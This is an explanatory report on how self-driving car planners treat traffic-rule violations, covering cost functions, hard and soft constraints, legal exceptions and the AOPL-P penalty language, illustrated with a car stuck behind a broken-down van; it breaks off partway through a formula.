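# Penalties for Breaking Traffic Rules in Self-Driving Car Planning

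## How a self-driving car plans, and what it means for it to break a rule

In a self-driving car, a computer steers, brakes and accelerates instead of a human driver. Its software has three broad jobs. Sensing turns readings from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a model of the surroundings, planning uses that model to choose a course of action, and acting turns the course of action into commands for the steering and the motor. Traffic rules mainly affect planning, and engineers call the software that does the planning the planner.

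*Overview of Tools Supporting Planning for Automated Driving* (Tong, Ajanovic and Stettinger, 2020) lists four layers of planning: the route through the road network, the path, the manoeuvre (such as a lane change) and the trajectory, which is the line the car will follow and its speed along it. The route may stay the same for a whole trip, but the planner recomputes the trajectory in every cycle of sensing, planning and acting because other cars move, lights change and pedestrians step off the kerb.

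### The planning loop

In each cycle, the trajectory planner generates candidate trajectories, tests and scores them, and sends the best one to the steering and motor. The car usually drives only the first part of that trajectory before the next cycle replaces it. *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning* (2018) uses a cost function for the scoring. This formula turns a whole trajectory into one number, and the planner picks the trajectory with the lowest number.

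Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, tested a planner with very simple ingredients. It generates fifteen candidates by combining five target speeds, from 20 to 100 per cent of the speed limit, with three sideways positions: the middle of the lane, a metre to the left of it and a metre to the right. A model of the car's motion plays each candidate forward. The planner then scores the results on collisions, the time left before a possible collision, progress, comfort, staying on the drivable surface and keeping to the direction of traffic, and it picks the highest score. (Some planners award points and take the maximum, others add up costs and take the minimum. Nothing turns on the difference.)

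The planner can't choose a path better than the best candidate on its list. None of those fifteen candidates changes lane, and the planner scored about 42 out of 100 on a benchmark of 80 difficult simulated scenes, some with parked vehicles in the way. Increasing the number to 60 with more candidates of the same sort brought the score to 43. When Distelzweig and colleagues kept the total at 60 but included candidates that followed the other lanes of the route, the score rose to about 64. Similarly, a penalty for crossing a line can only affect the car's behaviour if some candidates cross the line and others don't.

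Many newer planners learn from data how to generate candidate trajectories, how to score them, or both. *CLOVER* (2026) learns both, and represents each trajectory as eight future positions and headings, half a second apart, covering the next four seconds. According to *AlpaSafe* (2026), "planning becomes a selection problem" once a system has several trajectories.

Learning also changes where traffic rules enter the planning process. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) reports that the training objective of a learned planner usually contains no explicit traffic regulations, so compliance comes either as a by-product of training or from a filter that afterwards removes trajectories that break the rules. Waymo, an American operator of driverless taxis, uses such a filter. Its post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model that generates trajectories and a separate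 onboard layer that verifies them. That layer checks each trajectory against hard physical constraints and traffic laws, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Neither post explains how the car chooses when every available trajectory breaks at least one law.

Other planners leave out the geometry and work with a discrete plan, which is a sequence of actions. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) uses the example of a small simulated town where the car can either drive from one numbered location to another at a chosen speed or stop. One plan takes the car from location 6 to 8, then to 7, to 2, and to 1 at 45 mph. The first step breaks a rule because the street from 6 to 8 has a "Do not enter" sign. A discrete plan can cover a whole trip, and a person can read it and find the step that breaks a rule. It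 can't show whether the wheels crossed a painted line unless someone adds an action for that. A trajectory does show this, but typically only for the next few seconds.

### Constraints, costs and penalties

How does a rule get into the mathematics? Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, start from a car that has only to follow a path smoothly. Its cost function is

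$$J = C_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} e(i)^2 + C_2 \sum_{j=1}^{N-1} |\delta(j+1) - \delta(j)|$$

where $e(i)$ is the distance between the car and the desired path at the $i$-th of $N$ moments, $\delta$ is the steering angle, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are weights that the engineer picks. With a high $C_2$ the car steers gently and drifts somewhat off the path. With a low one it keeps tightly to the path, even if that takes large steering movements. Either behaviour is acceptable, and the weights only settle how much of one to give up for the other.

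Some requirements should not be traded off against others, so engineers make them hard constraints, which every acceptable plan must meet. A planner with a hard constraint against collisions rejects every trajectory that would hit a cyclist ahead, however smooth it is. A traffic rule can also be a hard constraint. If engineers enter a double yellow line as a boundary, the planner rejects every trajectory that crosses it.

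Hard constraints can conflict. Suppose a lorry pulls out of a driveway too close for the car to stop, and the only free space is across the double yellow line. Every trajectory now either hits the lorry or crosses the line. A planning problem like this, in which no plan meets all the hard constraints, is called infeasible. Gerdes and Thornton point out that each added constraint makes infeasibility more likely, and that the car must still do something when it happens.

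The common remedy is a soft constraint, which a plan may break at a cost. Keeping to the middle of the lane is an everyday case: the car gives up half a metre of it to get past a parked van with an open door. To soften the rule about the yellow line, the engineer introduces what mathematicians call a slack variable. Let $g(\tau)$ be the distance by which trajectory $\tau$ goes over the line, negative if the car stays on its own side. The hard version of the rule is $g(\tau) \le 0$. The soft version is

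$$g(\tau) \le s, \qquad s \ge 0, \qquad \text{with } w \cdot s \text{ added to the cost } J$$

so that $s$ measures how far over the line the car goes and $w$ is the price per metre. If $w$ is large enough, a car that faces the lorry crosses the line, and crosses it by as little as will do.

A penalty is the number a planner adds to a plan's cost for breaking a rule. More serious violations get larger penalties. On Tummala and Inclezan's illustrative three-point scale, driving at 38 mph on a 30 mph street has a penalty of one point, and driving at 52 mph has a penalty of three. These points are internal to the planner, not fines. A penalty can be fixed or grow with the extent of the violation. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, for example, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) measure violations in space and time. Their approach is a form of minimum-violation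 planning, which looks for the plan that breaks the rules least when the car can't follow them all.

### The broken-down vehicle

This report uses one example to compare the methods. A self-driving car is carrying a passenger along a two-lane road, with one lane in each direction, a solid centre line and a shoulder along the right edge. A van has broken down ahead and blocks the car's lane. Nobody is hurt, and nobody knows when a tow truck will come. The car can stop behind the van and wait, cross the solid line and pass on the left through the oncoming lane, or pass on the right over the shoulder. Suppose the car's rules forbid both crossing the line and driving on the shoulder, so waiting is the only option that breaks no rule.

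Halder and colleagues open with the example of a broken-down vehicle like this, and Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car that meets an obstacle on this kind of road.

The planning problem here is technically feasible, because a trajectory that stops behind the van meets every hard constraint. The trajectory planner therefore returns that trajectory every cycle and never registers a failure. The same scene is infeasible for a planner that must find a complete plan from start to destination, if the blocked road is the only way there. If the centre-line rule is a soft constraint that the trajectory planner may break only when no other plan is left, the car will never cross the line to pass the van, because it can always wait. For the car to move, the planner must also penalise lost progress, and that penalty must eventually exceed the penalty for crossing the line.

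While a stream of cars is coming the other way, every candidate that crosses the line fails the collision test, whatever its penalty. But the car plans repeatedly, and a few cycles later the road may be clear enough for the same manoeuvre to pass the test.

### Violations and exceptions

A violation, or noncompliance, is doing what an applicable rule forbids or failing to do what it requires. For example, a rule that generally forbids crossing a line may not apply to a driver whose lane is blocked, in which case crossing the line is not a violation.

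Florida has such a rule. The Florida Statutes' *No-passing zones* (2024) prohibits drivers from going to the left of the line in a marked zone, but the section "does not apply" to a driver who does so safely and briefly, and only as far as necessary, to avoid an obstruction. Because this is an exception, a car that passes the van within those limits has not violated that section, and there is nothing to penalise. The British government's guidance on *Road markings* has a similar exception for a stationary vehicle that blocks the lane. The California Vehicle Code's *Section 21460* (2024) allows drivers to cross double yellow lines for certain turns, among other cases, but it contains no exception for an obstruction, so the manoeuvre that Florida permits would violate that section.

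A driver can also have a good reason to break a rule that does apply. In *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Sartor and Wyner (2025) distinguish this case from explicit exceptions, giving the example of a driver who moves past a red light to make room for an emergency vehicle. In their proposed system, a roadside detector, such as a camera, records only the act. A second program, in the role of today's police officer or judge, receives the car's reasons and decides whether they mitigate the violation. The car has still broken the rule, but its reasons can affect the consequences.

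Tummala and Inclezan build exceptions into the rules themselves. A strict rule applies whenever its condition holds, while a defeasible rule applies unless another rule overrides it. In their town, the permission to drive through a green light is defeasible and the rule against speeding overrides it, so a car may not cross the junction on green at 65 mph where the limit is 45. The duty to stop for pedestrians who are crossing is strict, so no other rule can override it.

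A strict rule can never cease to apply, but the planner may still be allowed to consider plans that break it, so a strict rule is not necessarily a hard constraint. In AOPL-P, their language for writing rules and penalties, Tummala and Inclezan attach penalties to both strict and defeasible rules. A planner of this kind therefore has to work out which rules apply before it adds up any penalties. Otherwise it would penalize the car in Florida for a crossing that the law allows.

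### Four kinds of high-stakes situation

People who argue for letting a car break a rule usually cite high stakes, but high-stakes situations differ in how much time the car has and how well it can verify the reason for breaking the rule.

- In an imminent collision the car has perhaps a second or two to act, as when it must leave its lane to avoid a pedestrian or cyclist, one of the cases that D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, consider.
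- A blocked road, like the one with the van, leaves plenty of time and puts nobody in immediate danger, but the car gets no further unless it does something that the rules normally forbid.
- On an urgent trip, or when somebody threatens a passenger, the reason lies with the people on board (an injured passenger who needs a hospital, for example), and the planner's picture of the traffic may contain no trace of it.
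- At an emergency scene police officers or firefighters direct the traffic, sometimes against the signs and markings, and the law may give their directions precedence, as the New Jersey Revised Statutes (2023) do when an officer directs a driver across a no-passing line.

Engineers and lawyers have proposed four ways for a car to handle these situations. The first forbids it from breaking any rule, so it would wait behind the van. The second assigns a penalty to each violation, and the car chooses the plan with the lowest total. The third ranks the rules, and the car breaks a less important one when it must to keep a more important one. The fourth lets the car depart from a rule only as far as the law's existing exceptions and defences allow.

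## The case for rules that are never broken, and where they leave a car stuck

An engineer who wants a self-driving car to keep every traffic rule can make each rule a hard constraint, so that the planner trades off only goals such as comfort and travel time. Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) come close to this position in *No More Traffic Tickets*, a tutorial from the Technical University of Munich. They want developers to state the traffic rules explicitly and in one place, because today's software often contains them only implicitly and in fragments. They also want developers to use formal methods, techniques for proving that a system behaves as specified, to make sure the car keeps those rules.

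### Why forbid every violation?

The main argument in the tutorial by Althoff and colleagues is that an operator can fully control whether its cars follow the traffic rules, except when other road users break them, and can therefore avoid liability claims. They add that every accident caused by a car's own violation would erode public trust in automated vehicles.

Precise rules also make compliance easy to check. A computer can calculate whether a trajectory follows an exact rule, and an inspector who repeats the calculation gets the same answer. Checking whether a violation was justified is much harder, because that depends on how much weight somebody gave to the rule and to the reasons for breaking it.

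Another argument for unbreakable rules is that they make a car easier for other people to predict. Ma and Yu (2023), in *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving*, warn that cars which put collision avoidance before the law will confuse human drivers and may cause accidents. A driver with a green light enters the junction because the cross traffic has a red one. If some cars might run the red light when their calculations favour it, the driver can no longer rely on the signal.

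This argument is weaker for rules that people often break. Gerdes and Thornton recall that Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for the other cars to stop fully, and human drivers often rolled through.

Hard rules also keep convenience from influencing whether a car breaks a rule. Suppose a planner gives a penalty of ten points for crossing a solid line and one point for each minute of delay. After ten minutes behind an obstacle, the car crosses. A taxi company that wants quicker trips could raise the delay penalty to five points a minute, and the car would cross after two minutes, even though the penalty for crossing hadn't changed. If the line is a hard constraint, the car won't cross it however high the delay penalty is.

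Rules that are never broken still leave the car some freedom. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) describes a method for planning the motion of several vehicles at once, in which each vehicle pursues its own objectives as long as it meets the legal requirements. A vehicle doesn't have to satisfy the rules by the widest possible margin, so a car that must keep a safe distance needn't keep twice that distance.

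Finally, if the planner finds no plan that follows every rule, the car can usually stop and wait while it looks for another plan or somebody comes to help.

### How engineers prove compliance

Somebody has to translate a rule from legal language before a computer can check it. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), which shares the aim that vehicles "adhere to the rules at all times", describes the traditional method as drawing the rules into the scene as obstacles. A red light, for instance, becomes a wall across the road that disappears when the light changes. This works for simple, static rules but is less suited to rules about what the car did earlier or who should go first.

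Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, address vague phrases such as "maintaining safe distance". They write the rule in abstract logical form, then replace each vague phrase with an exact condition on position, velocity and acceleration. They verify the replacement with Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Isabelle can then generate the code that monitors whether a vehicle obeys the rule.

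Many researchers now write traffic rules in temporal logic, which adds words like "always" and "at some earlier time" to ordinary logic. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, use a stop-sign rule that looks like this, with their symbols put into words:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{passing line} \wedge \text{stop sign} \wedge \neg\,\text{traffic light} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{O}\,\mathbf{H}_{[0,\,3\text{ s}]}(\text{line ahead} \wedge \text{standing still})\big)$$

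$\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment", $\mathbf{O}$ means "at some moment up to now", and $\mathbf{H}_{[0,\,3\text{ s}]}$ means "throughout the preceding three seconds". So whenever the car passes a stop line with a stop sign and no traffic light, it must at some point have stood still in front of the line for three seconds.

Their program works on trajectories that another planner has produced. It finds when the trajectory would first break a rule, then estimates the last moment at which the car could leave the trajectory and still comply. It keeps the trajectory up to that point and recalculates only the rest. In one junction scene, the car would have failed to give way 1.8 seconds into the trajectory, and the program calculated that the car had to start braking by 1.0 seconds. On the repaired trajectory, the car stops and lets the other vehicle through.

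Lin and colleagues tested the program on 150 scenes from drone recordings of German motorways and urban roads. They picked scenes in which a real vehicle had broken a rule, and had the program repair that vehicle's trajectory. It succeeded in 98.5 per cent of the cases that combined speeding with following too closely, 98.9 per cent of the stop-line cases, and 75.0 per cent of the cases where a vehicle had failed to give way. Two planners that recalculated the whole trajectory succeeded in about a third of the give-way cases.

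These results are good evidence for hard rules, because in most of the scenes somebody broke a rule that a car could have kept. Where a repair failed, compliance may still have been possible, since the program considers only a selection of manoeuvres. But no scene lasted longer than four seconds, so the results provide little evidence about cases like a van blocking the road for an hour.

Proofs of compliance have other limits. Ma and Yu report that their system for motorway driving reduced the share of active violations to zero, but overall compliance rose only from 13.85 per cent to 84.46 per cent. A likely reason for such a gap is that other drivers can put a car in breach, for example by cutting in and leaving less than the safe distance. A proof also depends on the car's sensors. If they miss a stop sign, the planner can prove from their data that a trajectory is compliant even though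 it passes the sign without stopping. In their survey of the field, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) identify the link between perception and legal compliance as a source of significant difficulty.

### How the rules can exclude every plan

Tummala and Inclezan observe that research on software agents that know about norms, such as papers by Oren and colleagues (2011) and Alechina and colleagues (2012), is mostly about how to comply with them. Some designers go further and remove forbidden actions from the agent's options, so that it can't break a rule even if it has a reason to. Researchers call such agents regimented.

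Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, accept that it may be enough for a machine to conform to the law, whatever its reasons. They object on practical grounds to regimentation, which means designing an agent so that it can't break the rules. Regimentation suits a limited and predictable environment, but situations will arise on a public road that the designers didn't foresee. A regimented agent can't adapt to them, since it can only comply or not take part.

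A little set theory shows how an agent like this gets stuck. Let $P_i$ be the set of plans that rule $i$ permits, out of all the plans the car could physically carry out. With $n$ hard rules, the acceptable plans are the ones in every set:

$$P = P_1 \cap P_2 \cap \dots \cap P_n$$

Each new rule either leaves $P$ as it was or makes it smaller. Nothing guarantees that any plan is left at the end.

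In the earlier example of the broken-down van, the car's rules forbid crossing the solid line and driving on the shoulder. The car might also have a rule against obstructing traffic, which *Formal methods to comply with rules* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) lists among the rules of the road, alongside stopping at red lights and yielding.

| Manoeuvre | Rule 1: do not cross the solid line | Rule 2: do not drive on the shoulder | Rule 3: do not obstruct traffic |
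|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Pass on the left | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Pass on the right | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |

Under rules 1 and 2, the car can only wait. Under rules 1 and 3, it can only use the shoulder, and under rules 2 and 3, it can only use the oncoming lane. An engineer who tested the rules in pairs would therefore find no conflict, even though all three together leave the car no permitted option.

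When every way forward breaks a rule, the planner has no way to choose among them. Passing on the left breaks a rule whether the car has a clear view of an empty road or is just before a blind bend. The planner rejects both passes, and the rules don't rank the second as far worse.

Halder and colleagues give three reasons this happens: other road users break the rules, the rules in the software are too restrictive, or the car has made a wrong assumption. For example, another driver might park across the lane, the software might forbid using the shoulder even when a police officer waves the car onto it, or the car's map might show a solid line that a road crew has since replaced with a broken one.

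The software's own approximations can also rule out every plan. One comparison planner in Lin and colleagues' study replaced the area where two vehicles' paths crossed with a larger, simpler shape. This excluded so much space that the planner found no solution in two thirds of the give-way cases, while Lin and colleagues' own program repaired three quarters of them.

Althoff co-authored both the repair program and the planner by Halder and colleagues, which looks for the least bad violation. The two fit together because, when the repair program finds no compliant trajectory, Lin and colleagues propose using either one that relaxes the rules as little as possible or a fail-safe one. So even a group that has done much of the research on provable compliance plans for cases in which the car can't comply.

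### Constraint or cost?

In an early simulation from 2016, Gerdes and Thornton modeled a car that gets stuck in this way. The car's only aims are to follow the middle of its lane and to steer smoothly. An obstacle blocks the lane, and the car has the same three options as the car behind the van.

Gerdes and Thornton first made both lane boundaries hard constraints, and the car braked and stopped in its lane. It also stopped when the boundaries were soft constraints with a very high penalty for crossing them. Gerdes and Thornton concede that stopping might be the safest result for the car considered alone, but the car could not continue its journey, and together with the obstacle it now formed a larger obstacle for everybody behind them.

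When the soft boundaries had lower penalties, the car's behaviour depended on the size of those penalties. Where the road markings allow overtaking, a low penalty for crossing into the other lane made the car pass on the left. Avoiding collisions was still a hard constraint, so the car could use the oncoming lane only when it was free. Where the markings don't allow overtaking, an oncoming vehicle may be hidden from view until it is too late, and Gerdes and Thornton argue against a low penalty for entering the other lane there. In these zones, the car used the shoulder instead. An engineer could let it do so at speed, to keep traffic moving, or only after it had stopped and found no other way to proceed.

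Overtaking is lawful where the car passed on the left, so that pass isn't an example of a car breaking the law for a good reason. The pass over the shoulder comes closer to being one. The simulation shows that the same car in the same scene can stop, go left or go right, depending on how the engineer entered the boundaries. It can't show how often real cars meet such a scene, or which of the three choices leads to the fewest injuries.

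Gerdes and Thornton use the example to ask whether a traffic law is a constraint or a cost. They note that American drivers regularly exceed the speed limit by a few miles per hour, cross a double yellow line to get past a double-parked vehicle, and use the shoulder to pass a car waiting to turn left. People seem to weigh the law and the chance of a fine against other aims, such as getting home sooner. Gerdes and Thornton therefore suggest treating collision avoidance as a constraint and traffic laws as costs.

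The proposal is sensible, but the evidence for it is mainly about what human drivers do and expect of others. Supporters of hard rules can answer that speeding is dangerous as well as common, and that self-driving cars offer a chance to end the habit. Gerdes and Thornton themselves call the thought of a robotic car that systematically bends the law "somewhat unsettling". The stopped car is their stronger argument, because strict compliance there defeated the purpose of the trip and made the road worse for other people.

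### When the compliant plan takes too long

Even when a plan exists that follows every rule, it may get the car to its destination too late to be useful. In an example from Tummala and Inclezan's simulated town, a car has to drive from location 6 to location 10. The plan that breaks no rules goes the long way round, stops for a school bus and takes 67 units of time. A plan that enters a no-entry street and speeds on every stretch takes 30.

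The longer plan is fine for an ordinary trip, but it may not be if the passenger is bleeding and location 10 is a hospital. Suppose the car has to arrive within 40 time units. The framework can treat this limit as a hard constraint, but the plan that obeys the traffic rules takes too long to meet it. If the traffic rules are hard constraints too, the planner again has no plan to choose from.

The comparison makes the rule-breaking plan look better than it is, though. On its last stretch the car drives at 85 mph where the limit is 25, which could easily injure more people than it helps. The simulation also assigns each stretch a fixed time based on its speed band, regardless of length, so the 37-unit difference is a poor guide to the minutes saved on a real road. A more careful violation, such as driving slowly down the no-entry street when it is empty, would save less time but be easier to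 defend.

Waiting behind the van is an extreme case, a compliant plan with no arrival time at all.

### Better rules, a safe stop or a human

Defenders of hard rules can answer that a rule that leaves a car stuck is badly written and that engineers should rewrite it. For example, the safe-distance rule that Lin and colleagues use doesn't apply for the first three seconds after another vehicle cuts in, because the car behind is suddenly too close through no fault of its own. This gives the car time to drop back. The law also contains many exceptions that engineers can copy.

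In the van example, an exception to any one of the three rules would resolve the conflict. With an exception to the solid-line rule, the car passes on the left. With an exception to the shoulder rule, it passes on the right, and with an exception to the rule against obstruction, it waits. Whoever writes the exception has to decide which violation is the least bad, the same decision an engineer makes when setting penalties, but the decision comes earlier and anyone can read it in the rule.

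There are also many exceptions to write. Twenty conditions that can each be true or false give more than a million combinations. Most need no special treatment, but somebody has to find the ones that do, and Halder and colleagues call listing all the combinations in advance "cumbersome and often intractable". Language models might do some of this work. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents an automated pipeline that derives the driving requirements for a given traffic scenario from the law, since legal duties vary by situation and jurisdiction. This would help only with exceptions that lawmakers have already enacted.

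The reply that the car can simply stop deserves more weight, because it covers situations that nobody foresaw. A car that stops behind a van on a quiet street with a low speed limit is mostly a nuisance. But stopping is dangerous in places such as a railway crossing or a fast road just beyond the top of a hill. It can also endanger people far from the car if it blocks an ambulance.

Sudden stops can also be dangerous. *SanDRA* (2025) checks driving decisions made by a language model before the car acts on them. In a simulation of motorway traffic, adding formal traffic rules to the check brought the greatest improvement in keeping a safe distance. It also led to more emergency braking and less distance covered, particularly in dense traffic. The strictest version still had the most steps that were both collision-free and lawful, so the extra braking was worthwhile by that measure. However,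 the measure is less informative about the risk to traffic behind. If a driver following too closely hits a car that has braked hard, the law will often blame that driver, but people in both cars may be hurt.

Stopping can also break a rule, as the table shows. German law, for example, requires road users not to hinder others more than the circumstances make unavoidable. If the car could safely cross the line, the delay behind the van may be avoidable, so a planner can't assume that stopping is legal.

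The remaining option is to call a human. In the design by Halder and colleagues, a safety operator or an automatic checker has to approve every deliberate violation. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. This works well for the blocked road, where the operator has time to look at the cameras, but not for a lorry that pulls out a second or two ahead. Handing control to the passenger is no quicker, and Gerdes and Thornton doubt that someone who has been busy with other things could grasp the situation and steer in time.

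Once a human operator can authorise the car to cross the solid line, the car will sometimes break the rule, and the strict ban applies only to what it may do on its own. The planner still has to produce a trajectory for the operator to approve, and to choose a good one from the many ways to cross the line, it needs some measure of how bad each is.

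## Writing traffic rules with penalties attached

A planner choosing between plans that break the rules needs rules a computer can check and a numerical penalty for each violation. Tummala and Inclezan, computer scientists at Miami University in Ohio, provide both in their language AOPL-P. It is the most explicit version of the penalty approach. Each penalty has its own line next to its rule, so a lawyer or road safety official can find and challenge it.

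### Two uses for plans that break rules

Tummala and Inclezan study agents that break rules partly because an agent that follows every rule may be unable to achieve some high-stakes goals, such as helping in a rescue. In such cases, the agent should look for the plan whose violations do the least damage.

The second is that people break rules too, and simulating how they do it could help policymakers. Suppose a town wants to put a no-entry sign on a street that drivers use as a short cut. If simulated drivers keep using the street because the detour is long and the penalty is small, the town can change its plans before it puts up the sign. Glaze and Inclezan (2025), in *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents*, built a simulator with this use in mind. In their example, a mining robot must collect gold, silver and iron in that order. A cautious robot,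 which follows the rules and keeps to low-risk ground, needs 14 actions, while one that ignores the rules needs seven. A human controller can switch the robot between the two attitudes partway through the job.

These two uses call for different penalties. A simulation of human drivers should use the penalties that drivers expect, which depend on how likely the police are to catch them. A car's own planner should use penalties that reflect the harm a violation can do. If the police rarely enforce a stop sign, a low penalty for running it makes the simulation realistic but would make a car that planned with it dangerous. The second use also has less evidence so far, because Tummala and Inclezan compared their planner with an earlier planner and not with human drivers.

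### Permissions, prohibitions and duties

AOPL-P extends an older language called AOPL, the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language. A rule in AOPL has a conclusion about an action and a condition under which the conclusion holds. For an action $e$, the main conclusions are

- $\mathit{permitted}(e)$: the car may do $e$;
- $\neg\mathit{permitted}(e)$: the car may not do $e$;
- $\mathit{obl}(e)$: the car must do $e$;
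- $\mathit{obl}(\neg e)$: the car must refrain from $e$.

A rule can also cancel a duty, which AOPL writes as $\neg\mathit{obl}$.

The word "normally" in front of the conclusion makes a rule defeasible, and a rule without it is strict. If a strict rule and a defeasible rule conflict, the strict one wins. If two defeasible rules conflict, the author can add a "prefer" statement to settle which one applies. Inclezan, Harders and Tummala, in *A Framework for Defining Behavior Modes in Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, give the example of a robot moving through a building:

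$$
\begin{aligned}
d_1&:\ \textbf{normally}\ \mathit{obl}(\neg\mathit{enter}(r))\ \textbf{if}\ \mathit{fire}(r)\\
d_2&:\ \textbf{normally}\ \neg\mathit{obl}(\neg\mathit{enter}(r))\ \textbf{if}\ \mathit{fire}(r),\ \mathit{protective\ equipment}\\
&\ \ \ \mathit{prefer}(d_2, d_1)
\end{aligned}
$$

Rule $d_1$ requires the robot to stay out of any room $r$ that is on fire. Rule $d_2$ removes that duty for a robot in protective equipment, and the last line makes $d_2$ override $d_1$. A robot with the equipment can therefore enter the burning room without a violation. The "prefer" statement only determines which rule applies and doesn't rank violations by importance, unlike the rival method of ranked rules.

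A strict rule has no exceptions, but an agent can still violate it. In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Merhout and Inclezan (2026) point out that a plan that breaks a strict prohibition gets a penalty but remains under consideration.

The language builds on AOPL, which Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo published in 2008 to check whether an agent's actions comply with a set of rules. Meyer and Inclezan used AOPL to build a rule-abiding planner in *APIA* (2021). In 2023 Harders and Inclezan added a risky mode for emergencies, but this mode chose the shortest plan and ignored how serious the violations were. Tummala (2023) sketched a remedy in *Penalization Framework For Autonomous Agents Using Answer Set Programming*, in which the agent adds up penalties of one to three points over a whole plan. *Policies, Penalties, and Autonomous Agents* (2024) presented a working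 version, and the 2025 paper by Tummala and Inclezan extends it.

### The Traffic Norms rules

The simulated town in the 2025 paper has fourteen numbered locations and eleven rules, called Traffic Norms.

| Rule | Type | Content | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defeasible prohibition | Where the limit is under 55 mph, do not exceed it by more than 5 mph | 1 point for less than 10 mph over, 2 points for 10 to 19, 3 points for 20 or more |
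| 2 | Defeasible prohibition | Where the limit is 55 mph or higher, do not exceed it by more than 10 mph | 2 points for 10 to 19 mph over, 3 points for 20 or more |
| 3 | Strict duty to refrain | Do not enter a road marked "Do not enter" | 3 points |
| 4 | Strict prohibition | Do not roll through a stop sign | 2 points |
| 5 | Strict duty to refrain | Do not move when a school bus has stopped | 3 points |
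| 6 | Strict duty to act | Stop when pedestrians are crossing | 3 points |
| 7 | Defeasible permission | Drive through a junction on green | None |
| 8 | Defeasible permission | Drive on yellow | None |
| 9 | Strict duty to refrain | Do not cross a junction on red | 3 points |
| 10 | Preference | Rule 1 overrides rules 7 and 8 | None |
| 11 | Preference | Rule 2 overrides rules 7 and 8 | None |

Rules 1 and 2 describe custom rather than law. A car driving at 34 mph in a 30 mph zone exceeds the limit but gets no penalty, because it stays within the tolerance of rule 1. A plan with a total penalty of zero therefore complies with the Traffic Norms but may still break the highway code.

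The scale also assigns three points to failing to stop for pedestrians, the same as for speeding by 20 mph. Later in the paper, Tummala and Inclezan propose a much higher penalty, such as 50 points, for breaking the rules on pedestrians and school buses.

### From plain words to notation

In plain words, rule 1 forbids the car to drive from one location to the next at more than 5 mph over the limit, if that limit is under 55 mph. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two locations, $v$ the car's speed and $m$ the speed limit between them. In AOPL-P the rule is

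$$
\begin{aligned}
r_1(a, b, v, m):\ &\textbf{normally}\ \neg\mathit{permitted}(\mathit{drive}(a, b, v))\\
&\textbf{if}\ \mathit{speed\_limit}(a, b, m),\ m < 55,\ v > m + 5
\end{aligned}
$$

The part before the colon is the rule's label. It includes the locations and speeds, so each street and speed gets its own copy of the rule, and a violation can be traced to the place where it happened. Three more lines set the penalty, with $r_1$ short for the full label:

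$$
\begin{aligned}
&\mathit{penalty}(r_1, 1)\ \textbf{if}\ v - m < 10\\
&\mathit{penalty}(r_1, 2)\ \textbf{if}\ v - m \ge 10,\ v - m < 20\\
&\mathit{penalty}(r_1, 3)\ \textbf{if}\ v - m \ge 20
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line would give a car one point for driving 3 mph over the limit, but the rule doesn't apply at that speed. The one-point penalty therefore applies only between 5 and 10 mph over the limit.

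Rule 6 is simpler. If pedestrians are crossing at location $L$, the car must stop there, and if it doesn't, it gets three points:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&r_6(L):\ \mathit{obl}(\mathit{stop}(L))\ \textbf{if}\ \mathit{pedestrians\_are\_crossing}(L)\\
&\mathit{penalty}(r_6(L), 3)
\end{aligned}
$$

The Traffic Norms contain nothing about lanes, centre lines or shoulders, so they can't yet describe the car behind the broken-down van. An engineer could add an action for passing on the left and write Florida's law, in simplified form, like this:

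$$
\begin{aligned}
d_1(L)&:\ \textbf{normally}\ \neg\mathit{permitted}(\mathit{pass\_left}(L))\ \textbf{if}\ \mathit{solid\_line}(L)\\
d_2(L)&:\ \textbf{normally}\ \mathit{permitted}(\mathit{pass\_left}(L))\ \textbf{if}\ \mathit{solid\_line}(L),\ \mathit{lane\_blocked}(L)\\
&\ \ \ \mathit{prefer}(d_2(L), d_1(L))\\
&\ \ \ \mathit{penalty}(d_1(L), 2)
\end{aligned}
$$

With these lines, a car that passes the van gets no penalty, because $d_2$ overrides the prohibition. For California, whose law has no exception for an obstruction, the engineer would leave out $d_2$ and the "prefer" statement. The same manoeuvre would then carry a two-point penalty, but the planner could still choose it.

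### How the program finds a violation

A program translates the AOPL-P rules into answer set programming (ASP), in which a programmer states a problem as logical rules and a solver computes the solutions. Here, each solution is a plan and the penalties it incurs.

A plan consists of numbered time steps, starting at zero. At each step, the ASP program first determines which rules apply. A strict rule applies if its condition holds. A defeasible rule applies only if its condition holds, no applicable rule reaches the opposite conclusion, and no rule that the author prefers to it has a condition that holds.

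The program then compares each applicable rule with what the car does at that step. There are three ways to violate a rule:

- The car does something that the rule forbids, such as driving at 45 mph where the limit is 15.
- The car omits something that the rule requires, such as stopping for pedestrians.
- The car does something that it had a duty to refrain from, such as entering a no-entry street.

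In ASP, the case of the forbidden action looks like this:

$$
\begin{aligned}
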